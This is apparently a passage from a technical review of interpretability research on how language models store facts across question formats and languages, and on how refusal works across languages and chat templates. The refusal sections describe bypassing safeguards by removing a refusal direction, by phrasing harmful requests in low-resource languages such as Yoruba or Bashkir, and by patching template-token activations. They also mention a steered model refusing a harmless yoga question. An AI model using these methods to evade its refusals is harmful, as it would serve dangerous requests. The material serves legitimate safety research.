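### Masks for one fact in one format

The second test looks for the parts of a finished model that support a fact in a given format. Elhelo and colleagues used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Gemma-2 models with 9 and 27 billion, and kept only facts that the model answered well in every format. They dropped sentence completion and added questions that need two steps of reasoning. For each pair of fact and format, they trained a binary mask, which marks each attention head and MLP neuron to keep or switch off. Training minimises

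L(m) = L_nec + L_suff + L_spec + β L_spar

For the open question "What is the capital of France?", the four terms work as follows:

- **Necessity (L_nec):** Switching off the selected parts should reduce the probability of "Paris" to chance level, which is 0 for an open question and 0.25 for four options.
- **Sufficiency (L_suff):** The team replaces "France" with a placeholder such as "xx", then copies in the selected parts' activations from the normal question. The model should answer "Paris" again.
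- **Specificity (L_spec):** Neither intervention should change the model's answers about other countries in the same format, or about France in other formats.
- **Sparsity (L_spar):** The mask should select as few parts as possible, with β setting the weight of this term.

The team tested the masks on wordings they had not used in training. The results they present as representative are for countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B. Ablating a mask's parts reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Copying in the activations recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. In Gemma-2-27B, ablation reduced accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 10% to 93%, and changed the other accuracies by at most 2%.

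Separation was cleaner for formats in which the model produces the answer than for those in which it judges one. The team scored each mask, with 0 meaning a complete loss on the target and no other damage, and higher scores meaning less clean separation. The average was 0.11 for producing answers and 0.21 for judging them.

### Separate stores or separable parts of one

Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models keep task-specific encodings of individual facts, but the way they trained the masks favours this result. The specificity term rewarded masks that did not affect other formats, and each new mask for a fact had to exclude any part that an earlier one had used.

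They checked the second problem by retraining the masks without the ban on shared parts. The new masks worked about as well and still hardly overlapped, so the ban didn't cause the separation. For the same fact in two formats, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.05 for neurons and 0.006 for heads. Random sets of neurons from the same layers overlapped by only 0.004, so the two formats may share a small core of neurons.

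This check keeps the specificity term. If two formats share a neuron, switching it off will hurt both, so the term penalises any mask that includes it. The search will therefore tend to avoid any shared store and select parts that matter mainly to one format.

The same difficulty affects the paper's argument against a shared store with a separate reader for each format. Ablating such a store should damage the fact in every format, and ablating a reader should damage every fact in its format. The masks have neither effect, and Elhelo and colleagues take this to rule out both components. But a mask with either effect would have scored badly in training. The sufficiency test can't rule out a shared store either, because the copied activations come from a run whose prompt contained "France" and may carry an answer that the store supplied earlier in the network.

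Redundancy is another possibility, as it was for the alternative IOI circuits. A model might hold several copies of a fact that every format uses to slightly different degrees. A search over all its neurons could then find a combination that one format depends on more than the others do. Elhelo and colleagues accept that they haven't established how many sets of parts encode a fact, within a format or across formats. They suggest searching repeatedly within one format, excluding the parts already found. One could also train two masks independently for the same fact and format. If those overlapped by only 0.05 as well, the low overlap between formats would not be evidence that the formats use different neurons. Another test would be to drop the penalty for damage to other formats and see whether the masks converge on the same neurons.

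The masks are therefore good evidence that a fact has separable parts, but only weak evidence that the model keeps separate stores of it. Separable parts alone can cause practical problems, because an intervention can break a fact in one format and leave it nearly intact in the others.

### Facts that return during chain-of-thought

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought) can sometimes recall facts that it misses when it answers directly. Elhelo and colleagues suspected that reasoning gives the model access to encodings of the fact that are tied to other question formats. For example, before choosing an option in a multiple-choice question, the model can write that a landmark is in Egypt, which is closer to answering an open question.

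They tested this with the same masks, on questions asking Gemma-2-9B which country a landmark is in. Ablating the format's own encoding reduced direct accuracy by 20% to 72%, depending on the format, but reduced accuracy with reasoning by only 12% to 30%. They then ablated encodings from other formats, choosing the most damaging one for each fact. This reduced direct accuracy by at most 8% and accuracy with reasoning by 11% to 31%.

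The design of the second comparison favours the team's hypothesis, because they trained each mask to preserve direct answers in other formats but not answers with reasoning. A reasoning trace can also run to 200 tokens, which gives an ablation more chances to do harm. Ablating random sets of neurons of the same size during reasoning would show how much of the damage is not specific to the masked neurons. In practical terms, the first result is clearer, since it shows that the model can still produce a fact, by whatever route, after losing the parts that its direct answers depended on.

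### Which stages of recall languages share

A model has to recall the same fact when a question is translated. Earlier work on English had divided recall into three steps. The model gathers information about the subject at the subject's last token, moves that information and the requested relation to the end of the prompt, and extracts the answer there. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) asked where language plays a role in this process. They copied the internal state at the last token of an English prompt into a run on a prompt in another language, one layer at a time.

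In one experiment, the prompts shared a relation but had different subjects, such as "France's capital is" and "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is"). At some layers, patching the state from the first prompt into the second made models answer the second prompt in the language of the first, which would be "Berlin" rather than "Berlín" in this example. The copied state therefore specified a relation and an output language but did not yet contain an answer, and it worked on a subject that the model had read in another language.

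In a second experiment, the two prompts had the same subject but different relations, as with "France's capital is" and "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is"). Patching at middle layers often produced the capital in the second prompt's language, here "París", so the relation reaches the last token before the output language does. This was true of XGLM and EuroLLM, which have the same general design as GPT-2. In mT5, which reads the prompt with a separate encoder, the relation and the output language seemed to arrive at about the same time.

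Fierro and colleagues conclude that models represent subjects and relations in largely the same way across languages, but that extraction depends on the language. This fits the IOI results, where four languages shared most components but not all signals. Their conclusion applies only to successful recall, because they excluded facts that a model got wrong in the language of the prompt.

Studies have traced some wrong answers to the language-dependent stage. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to read a prediction from each layer. When they asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the middle layers favoured "Ottawa", in English, but the model answered "Toronto" in Chinese. But the shared stage isn't always in English. In BLOOM, whose training data were 31% English compared with 90% for LLaMA2, the middle layers favoured words from a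 mixture of mainly Latin-script languages.

Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found that most errors start before the model changes language. In Llama-3.2-3B, the right English answer appeared in the middle layers for only 21.7% of wrong answers. In the other 78.3%, the model never retrieved it. *Lost in Multilinguality* identifies the change of language as the main point of failure. Part of the disagreement is probably because *Lost in Multilinguality* examined errors on facts that the model got right in English.

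Lu and colleagues also found that, in the final stage, the same layers can produce the same word with different activity, and that one pattern works better than the other. When recalling a fact, Llama-3.2-3B often fails to turn its internal English answer into Spanish, even though it can translate the same word on request. Layers 22 to 27 handle most of the conversion in both cases, but the cosine similarity between their MLP activations averaged only 0.5. During recall, the team added the average difference between the model's states on translation prompts and on recall prompts at layer 21. Among cases with the right English answer in the middle layers, the share that ended in a correct final answer rose from 40% to 68%.

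A fact learned in one language may not be available in others, even when the languages share representations. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, within each language, a model was more likely to recall facts that had appeared more often in its training data. It recalled nearly all the Russian facts that had appeared more than a thousand times. The model may need enough examples in each language to connect that language's names and phrasings to the shared representation, much as it seems to need practice with each question format.

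### Edits made in one language

Editing methods such as ROME and AlphaEdit change a fact by rewriting weights in MLP blocks. They treat a block as a memory in which the activation for a subject (the key) retrieves an output (the value). Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues edited facts in Llama-3.1-8B in English and tested the edits in four other languages (*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, 2026). They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. On a standard set of altered facts, AlphaEdit succeeded 97% of the time in English and 90% in German, but only 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu.

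To explain the gap, Verma and colleagues compared the change that an English edit makes to a block's output, r₁, with the change that an edit in the target language would make, r₂. Only a fraction α of the English change reaches the target language's key, which leaves a gap of g = r₂ − αr₁. They split the gap into two parts:

‖g‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖r₂⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖²

Here γ measures how much of the required change lies along the English one, and r₂⊥ is the part of the required change at right angles to the English one. With ROME at layer 20, the averages for Hindi were α = 0.025, γ = 0.231 and ‖r₂⊥‖/‖r₁‖ = 0.901. The first term is then about 0.04 and the second about 0.81. Most of the gap is therefore at right angles to the English edit, so strengthening that edit would not close it.

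An experiment supports this account. The team fine-tuned the model to give translations of the same fact more similar internal states. For Hindi, α rose from 0.025 to 0.618, but ROME's success rate barely moved, from 49.6% to 50.2%. In German, success fell from 73% to 61%, although α had risen there as well. (ROME is a weak editor in this setting, with a success rate of only 51% in English.)

These results are compatible with the evidence for shared representations. An editing method searches for an output that makes the model give a particular answer, and that answer has different tokens in English and Hindi. The mismatch may therefore come from the language-dependent extraction that Fierro and colleagues described. Verma and colleagues also point out that a model doesn't necessarily retrieve a fact at the layers where an editor writes it. Choosing the best layer for each fact reduced the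 mismatch in direction only slightly, to between 0.77 and 0.80.

### Unlearning checked in one format or script

Unlearning methods aim to remove knowledge from a trained model, such as private or dangerous information. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget facts about 200 well-known people and measured how far the removal carried over between question formats. One method, rejection tuning, trains the model on question-and-answer pairs to say that it doesn't know. Another, gradient ascent, trains it on ordinary text to make the target passages less likely. The table gives the relative fall in the probability of the right answer.

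| Question format | Rejection tuning: target facts | Rejection tuning: unrelated facts | Gradient ascent: target facts | Gradient ascent: unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 58% | 48% | 42% | 8% |
| Fill in the blank | 34% | 29% | 49% | 21% |
| Multiple choice | 6% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Answer spelled out letter by letter | 19% | 14% | 15% | 4% |

After rejection tuning, open questions suggest substantial forgetting, while multiple choice shows almost none. Guessing limits how far the multiple-choice score can fall, but with four options the measured forgetting could still reach about 65%. Scores on unrelated facts also show that much of the apparent forgetting was not specific to the targets. The model had largely learned to refuse open questions. The failure of rejection tuning in other formats is therefore poor evidence that the model stores a fact separately for each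 format, although it matters just as much to someone relying on the removal.

Ye and colleagues' own method gives some evidence that the formats share a step. It changes one MLP block so that the model treats the target person's name as someone else's. On Llama-3, this reduced the probability of the right answer in every format more than any of the four other methods did. The reduction was 71% on open questions and 25% on multiple choice, compared with at most 8% for unrelated facts. If changing how the model recognises the subject affects all four formats, they probably all depend on that recognition. The format-specific parts that Elhelo and colleagues found could then belong to later steps, as the language-specific ones seem to.

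No single question format is a safe choice for the final check of whether a model has forgotten a fact. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found stronger forgetting on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank ones. But in Ye and colleagues' experiment, gradient ascent had its largest effect on fill-in-the-blank questions.

The script a question is written in can also affect whether a model appears to have forgotten a fact. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, removed invented facts from Llama 3 in English and tested the same facts in other languages. The model was not clearly different from one that had never learned the facts when tested in English, Spanish, Italian or Hindi written in Latin letters, but it was when tested in Hindi written in its native script. Both Hindi versions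 use the same language, so a difference in meaning probably isn't the cause.

Lizzo and Heck also intervened on the weights. Removing a subspace common to several languages caused forgetting in all of them, while removing a part specific to one language mainly affected that language. So in these models, a fact depends on both shared and language-specific parts of the weights, at least when the model learned it through fine-tuning. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), an earlier paper from the same team, suggests that unlearning in several languages at once is a partial remedy, since it produced stronger and more even forgetting in languages the procedure had not used.

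## Removing and adding the refusal direction across languages

Chat models that reliably refuse harmful requests in English often comply with the same requests in Yoruba or Tajik. To find out why, researchers alter the refusal direction, a single signal in the model's activations, and measure how refusal changes in each language.

### How researchers find and test the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. For each of these positions i and each layer l, they computed a difference of means:

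r(i, l) = mean of x(i, l) on harmful prompts − mean of x(i, l) on harmless prompts

Here x(i, l) is the residual stream at that position and layer. Suppose the stream had only two dimensions and averaged (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then r would be (2, 0), because the two averages differ only along the first axis.

To remove the direction, the team subtracted the part of the stream that lies along it:

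x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1. In the example, (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). To add the direction, they used x′ = x + r, which moves the harmless average of (1, 1) to the harmful average of (3, 1).

Each combination of position and layer gives one candidate for r. The team tested the candidates on separate prompts, looking for the one that best prevented refusal when removed and best induced it when added, with little effect on the model's other behaviour.

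The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but far fewer once the refusal direction was removed. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These results show that refusal depends on the direction and that adding it is enough to produce refusal.

Neither test shows what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Later work separates harmfulness from refusal, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds several refusal directions within one language.

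### Transfer among fourteen languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, machine-translated the English prompts into 13 other languages to make the PolyRefuse dataset. They measured compliance, the share of 572 harmful requests that a model did not refuse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 1.9% of the requests in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. The team calls a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it, and Yoruba was the clear exception.

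Removing the English refusal direction substantially raised compliance in every safety-aligned language and every model tested. Removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also brought compliance close to or above 90% in the other safety-aligned languages. Refusals in all these languages therefore depend on a shared signal. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the English direction also raised compliance in Yoruba, from 57% to 87%.

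Adding the English refusal direction reduced Gemma's compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel. However, the team discarded harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse before computing each direction, so the similarity is better evidence about requests where refusal works than about those where it fails.

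Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie close to their own group and far from the other. English scored highest in all three models they compared. In Llama, it scored 0.50 and German scored 0.22. But the score doesn't predict which languages will fail. Yoruba scored 0.32 in Llama, higher than German, even though Llama complied with most of the Yoruba requests and hardly any of the German ones. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same reversal. The team suggests that the Yoruba clusters are poorly separated but compact, and compactness would raise the score.

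Another experiment by the team suggests that the model can often still refuse the harmful requests it answers. They computed the average difference in activations between harmful requests the model had answered and those it had refused. Subtracting this difference from the activations on answered requests made the model refuse nearly all of them.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clear exception, so it was hard to tell whether other languages with weak refusal would behave the same way. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added three languages to PolyRefuse and repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table shows compliance with harmful requests.

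| Language | No intervention | English direction removed | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% |

The results for Belarusian are much like those for the safety-aligned languages in the earlier study. In Bashkir and Tajik, adding the refusal direction cuts compliance with harmful requests by about half, but the model still answers two in five.

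These results come from one model and one author, who relied on machine translation. Ivanova lacked native proficiency in the three languages tested, checked the translations using a knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and had the least confidence in the Bashkir ones. Translation errors could inflate the compliance figures, because every response that isn't a refusal counts as compliance, even an irrelevant one written because the model misunderstood a garbled request.

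### How a ceiling can imitate transfer

Ivanova also removed directions computed from the other languages. With the Tajik direction removed, Qwen complied with 88.6% of harmful Bashkir requests, compared with 87.9% without the removal. This does not show that the Tajik direction transfers to Bashkir, because compliance had little room to rise and would have stayed high after almost any intervention.

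To correct for this ceiling, Ivanova divides the change by the room available:

Δ = (c_post − c_base) / (1 − c_base)

Here c_base is compliance before removal and c_post is compliance after it. Since 1 − c_base is the original refusal rate, Δ is the net share of refusals that disappear. Removing the Tajik direction in Bashkir gives Δ = (0.886 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.007 / 0.121, or about 0.06. Removing the English direction gives 0.098 / 0.121, or 0.81.

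| Direction removed | Compliance in Bashkir afterwards | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.977 | 0.81 |
| Belarusian | 0.895 | 0.13 |
| Tajik | 0.886 | 0.06 |
| Bashkir | 0.722 | −1.30 |

The raw compliance rates after removing the English and Tajik directions differ by only nine percentage points, but removing the English direction eliminates most of the refusals, while removing the Tajik direction eliminates hardly any. Removing Bashkir's own direction makes the model refuse more often, so Δ is negative.

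The correction also magnifies noise when the denominator is small. A change of one percentage point in compliance moves Δ by about 0.08 in Bashkir, compared with 0.01 in English. Ivanova describes the Belarusian direction's effect on Bashkir as weak but positive, but the 95% confidence interval for compliance after removing that direction is 0.869 to 0.921, which includes the baseline of 0.879. The interval for the English direction, 0.965 to 0.988, is well above the baseline.

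Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language. This seems too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian (Δ = 0.63) and from 5% to 33% in English (Δ = 0.30), so the activations on Tajik prompts seem to contain part of the shared signal. Removing the Bashkir direction gave a Δ of about 0.25 in Belarusian and 0.01 in English.

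Some of the weakness may also come from the layer at which the directions were compared. The English direction came from layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it. Bashkir and English aligned best at around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik and English at around layers 20 to 25. A comparison at one fixed layer can therefore miss alignment at another.

### Three explanations for the missing refusals

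There are at least three possible reasons why a model seldom refuses in a language such as Bashkir. It may refuse by a different mechanism there, and a less effective one. It may have the same mechanism as in English, but Bashkir requests may rarely trigger it. Or it may have barely learned to refuse in Bashkir at all, perhaps because it can't tell which requests are harmful. The explanations lead to different predictions:

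| Explanation | Removing the English direction | Adding it in increasing amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Different mechanism | Most refusals remain | Unclear, since this could activate the English mechanism |
| Same mechanism, rarely triggered | Most refusals disappear | The model refuses harmful requests well before harmless ones |
| Refusal barely learned | Few refusals to remove | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise together, or neither rises |

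The removal results are evidence against a different refusal mechanism in each language. The English refusal direction accounts for 81% of refusals in Bashkir and 89% in Tajik. Different components could still write to that direction in each language.

Removal can't easily distinguish the other two explanations, because either would leave only a few refusals that depend on the English direction. The addition results favour a mechanism that works but is rarely triggered. When Ivanova added the English direction, Qwen refused more than half of the harmful Bashkir requests, so the later steps that turn the direction into a refusal must work for many Bashkir prompts. But Ivanova reports this test only for harmful requests. With the direction added, a model that couldn't recognise harm in Bashkir might have refused just as many harmless ones.

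Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, added the English refusal direction to the activations of several models. In Llama-3-8B, this increased refusal of harmful requests, but the model also refused 96% to 100% of harmless ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the direction at the same strength had different effects in different languages. In Igala, a Nigerian language, refusals of harmful requests rose from 2% to 51%, while the model refused only 6% of harmless requests. In Hausa, refusals of harmful requests rose from 4% to 55%, but the model also refused 50% of harmless ones. The Igala result suggests a refusal mechanism that was present but not being triggered, while the Hausa result suggests that the model could hardly tell the two kinds of request apart. Without the harmless requests as a control, both languages would have looked like successes.

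These figures should be treated with caution. Faruna's study has a single author, and many of the smaller models' "refusals" were statements that they were unsure of the language. Faruna also reports that Qwen2.5-7B refused only 11% of harmful requests in Arabic without intervention, while Wang and colleagues measured about 84% for the same model. The two studies used different prompts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that they also measured refusal differently.

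### Whether the model recognises the harm

The second explanation holds only if the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones when it fails to refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested this on three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages, they also refused 9.8% of harmless requests.

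The team computed one direction from all ten high-resource languages and scored each request by its projection onto that direction. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. This ordering held in low-resource languages, but harmful requests scored lower there and so were less likely to reach the range in which the models usually refuse. When the team added the direction, lower-resource languages needed a larger amount to reach their highest refusal rate, as expected if the signal started out too weak. Some requests still got an answer, so a weak signal is not the whole explanation.

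Aziz and colleagues then trained a classifier to decide when to add the direction and when to remove it, using up to 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. This increased the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points without intervention to 54.5. The improvement shows that the activations contain usable information about harm, but the external classifier, rather than the model, was using it.

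*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a study of 18 languages, reaches a similar conclusion for mid-resource languages, but not for the least-resourced ones. It grouped the languages into four tiers by the amount of training data available and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the multilingual Aya-Expanse-8B. Llama's average compliance with directly translated requests was about 8% in the top tier and over 70% in the lower two.

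Ifebi and colleagues model refusal as a threshold, so a model refuses only if its activations project far enough onto the refusal direction. In the third tier, which contains Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, probes still detected harmful requests well even where the models often complied. They describe the refusal mechanism there as intact but untriggered. In the lowest tier, the probes did worse, and for Yoruba and Zulu they were close to chance in late layers. The researchers conclude that the representation of harm itself breaks down in these languages, which is closer to the third explanation.

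This evidence comes from probes and geometric measures, not from tests that remove or add the refusal direction. The angle between each language's harm subspace and the English one is also hard to interpret, because misalignment alone doesn't prevent refusal. The subspaces were almost at right angles to the English one in the lowest-tier languages, but they were already 40° to 65° away from it in top-tier languages such as German and French, in which the models mostly refuse.

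The two studies disagree about Yoruba, although both tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their prompts may explain part of the disagreement. The harmless requests in PolyRefuse come from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, so they can also differ from the harmful ones in topic and style. Aziz and colleagues may therefore have measured some differences that have little to do with harm. Ifebi and colleagues made a stricter comparison by changing only the harmful phrases in each request and keeping its structure and length. The near-chance results for Yoruba also came from late layers, while Aziz and colleagues used earlier ones.

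Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found even less of the English signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They took the average difference between harmful and harmless requests in each language and measured how much of the English direction it recovered. In the main results, which cover three models, the figure was below 10% in every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. Native speakers had corrected the translations, so poor wording is a less likely cause here than in Ivanova's study.

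Oppong and colleagues take this as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm. It is weaker evidence against a shared refusal mechanism, because they measured activations without generating answers. In Ivanova's experiment, removing the English direction eliminated most Bashkir refusals even though the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it. If harmful requests in Twi barely move the activations along the English direction, the mechanism could be the same as in English but receive too little input.

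### A test that would decide

The most informative experiment would combine features of these studies. It would start with matched harmful and harmless requests, written or checked by native speakers. Researchers would remove the English refusal direction to see whether existing refusals depend on it. They would then add the direction in increasing amounts and record refusals of both kinds of request, using a random direction of the same size as a control. If the model refused harmful requests at strengths where it still answered harmless ones, it would have a working refusal mechanism that normally gets too weak a signal.

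Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied refusal in English and five Indian languages. They used Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model in which each layer sends every token to a few of its 128 "experts", small MLP blocks that specialise in different inputs. The difference between harmful and harmless requests lay in nearly the same direction in all six languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the others in the middle of the network. When they added such a direction while the model generated its answer, it refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size produced refusals about 13% of the time.

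This is the clearest support for a shared mechanism that is rarely triggered, but it may not apply to models that answer directly. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning first, mostly in English letters even when the prompt is in an Indian language, so it may rely on English to reach a refusal.

The same study also contains the best evidence that different languages use different components. Kompella and Mahajan ranked the experts in each layer by how strongly their use correlated with harm, then compared the top ten in English with the top ten in each Indian language. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.43 in the middle of the network and 0.03 in the last layer. They suggest that separate sets of experts turn the shared signal into a refusal in different languages. But random sets would overlap by about 0.04, so the last layer may contain no experts that respond reliably to harm, which would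 make its top ten mostly noise.

Ablating each language's experts would help settle this. If removing the Hindi experts stopped refusals in Hindi but not in English, the two languages would rely on different components after a shared signal. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) takes a similar approach with individual neurons. It uses interventions to identify the neurons that affect refusal in each language, then finds which of them are shared with English.

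## Refusal under changed chat templates and jailbreak framings

The language experiments suggest that refusal takes at least two steps. The model has to detect that a request is harmful, and that detection has to trigger a refusal. A new context could disrupt either step, and in both cases the user would see the model answer a harmful request. English-only studies have separated the steps by changing the chat template around a request or the framing of the request itself.

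### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A chat template is the fixed set of special tokens that wraps each message in a chat model. A marker after the user's request closes the user's turn, and in many models a header then opens the assistant's. These tokens are identical for every request, but through attention, the model's activations at them can carry information about the preceding text. Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction from activations at tokens that follow the request.

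Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the request with the last token of the template in Llama2-Chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, so the informative prompts are the exceptions: harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. The team scored each activation h by

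s(h) = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless)

where each μ is an average activation at the same token and layer. A positive score means that the activation looks more like a harmful request that the model refuses than like a harmless one that it answers.

At the last token of the request, harmful requests scored positive on average even when the model answered them, and harmless requests scored negative even when it refused them. At the last token of the template, harmful requests that the model answered scored negative on average, and harmless requests that it refused scored positive. The score therefore mostly tracks harmfulness at the end of the request and whether the model will refuse at the end of the template.

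These are averages, and the pattern is less consistent across individual prompts. When the team classified requests by the sign of the score at the request's last token, averaged over layers, they correctly labelled 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama2 had answered, but only 59.3% for Llama3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. So many of the failures in the two newer models may begin at the first step, because the model did not represent the request as harmful.

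Zhao and colleagues also computed a direction at each token by subtracting one of the two averages there from the other. In Llama2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

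Since both directions cause refusals, the team needed a task in which their effects would differ. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". The right reply for a harmless request is "No", which is also how a refusal might start. Adding the harmfulness direction switched this reply to "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful, while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction switched the reply from "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

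So the two directions do different things. Whether the refusal direction leaves the judgement of harm untouched is harder to say. It may push the model towards words such as "No" so strongly that a change in the judgement underneath would never show in the reply. (Subtracting it on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", so it does seem to act on the reply itself.)

Two further results fit the idea that recognising harm leads to refusal. The harmfulness direction varied between categories of risk while the refusal direction stayed much the same, which is what we would expect if many kinds of harm trigger a common response. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests, it began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed.

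### Removing the template tokens

If refusal forms at the template tokens, deleting those tokens should weaken it. Zhao and colleagues gave the three models harmful requests with and without the tokens that normally follow the request.

| Model | Refused without the tokens | Refused with them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 58.9% | 96.0% | 37.1 points |
| Qwen2 | 81.3% | 98.0% | 16.7 points |
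| Llama2 | 85.3% | 100.0% | 14.7 points |

Refusals fell in every model, but most remained. The fall also has a simpler explanation. Without the closing tokens, the model has no sign that the user has finished, so it may continue writing the request. Responses counted as refusals only if they contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a continuation of the user's text would count as a failure to refuse.

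The refusals that survived without the template are more relevant to mechanism switching. The model might produce the same refusal signal at another token, or it might refuse through a mechanism that doesn't need the signal. Removing the refusal direction from the model's activations on prompts without a template would distinguish these possibilities. If the remaining refusals disappeared, the model would be using the same mechanism at a different token.

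### The template-anchoring hypothesis

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that safety training teaches models a shortcut, in which they rely too heavily on information gathered in the template tokens when deciding whether to refuse. An attack that disturbs this information could then stop a model from refusing. They tested this on six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using pairs of harmful and harmless requests with equal numbers of tokens.

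They first measured where each attention head looks from the final template token:

δ_R = attention to region R on harmful requests − attention to region R on harmless requests

In all six models, the attention heads with the largest shifts tended to attend less to the request and more to the template when the request was harmful. One head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct attended to the noun "tea" when the request was harmless, but to the word "assistant" in the template when it was harmful.

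Attention weights don't show what the model relies on, so the team patched activations. As the model processed the last template token of a harmful prompt, they replaced the values that attention heads would copy from earlier tokens with the corresponding values from the harmless prompt. They patched either the request tokens or the template tokens, starting with the heads that mattered most, and measured how far the final activation moved towards compliance. Replacing template values in a small number of heads moved it a long way, while replacing request values had little effect. In most models, this difference remained as they patched more heads.

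The request still matters, because all the information about harm comes from it. The patching shows that this information reaches the last token mainly through the template tokens, with little coming directly from the request.

The compliance measure is a projection inside the model, so Leong and colleagues also checked the model's written answers. They left harmful requests unchanged and replaced only template values while the model generated its response. The models then complied about as often as under three kinds of jailbreak, or more often. The two Llama 3 models, which had resisted some of those jailbreaks well, were also vulnerable to this intervention.

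*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports the same concentration in other model families, including DeepSeek and gpt-oss. The researchers inserted the assistant header partway through an answer and read the activations at that point. Activations at the inserted tokens separated harmful from harmless content far better than those at the generated tokens, and the separation improved as the answer grew longer. This supports the idea that header tokens collect information about harmfulness wherever they occur. Leong and colleagues do not claim that every safety-trained model depends on these tokens.

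### Several refusal directions in one language

Most of these experiments use a single refusal direction for each model. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for additional refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They used gradient descent, rather than averaging activations, to find a direction that passes the usual tests of inducing refusal when added and preventing it when removed, with as few side effects as possible.

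Removing the optimised directions had fewer side effects than removing the usual difference-of-means direction. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answering, removing the difference-of-means direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score by 8.3 points, while removing the optimised direction lowered it by 4.4. The difference-of-means direction probably carries some information unrelated to refusal.

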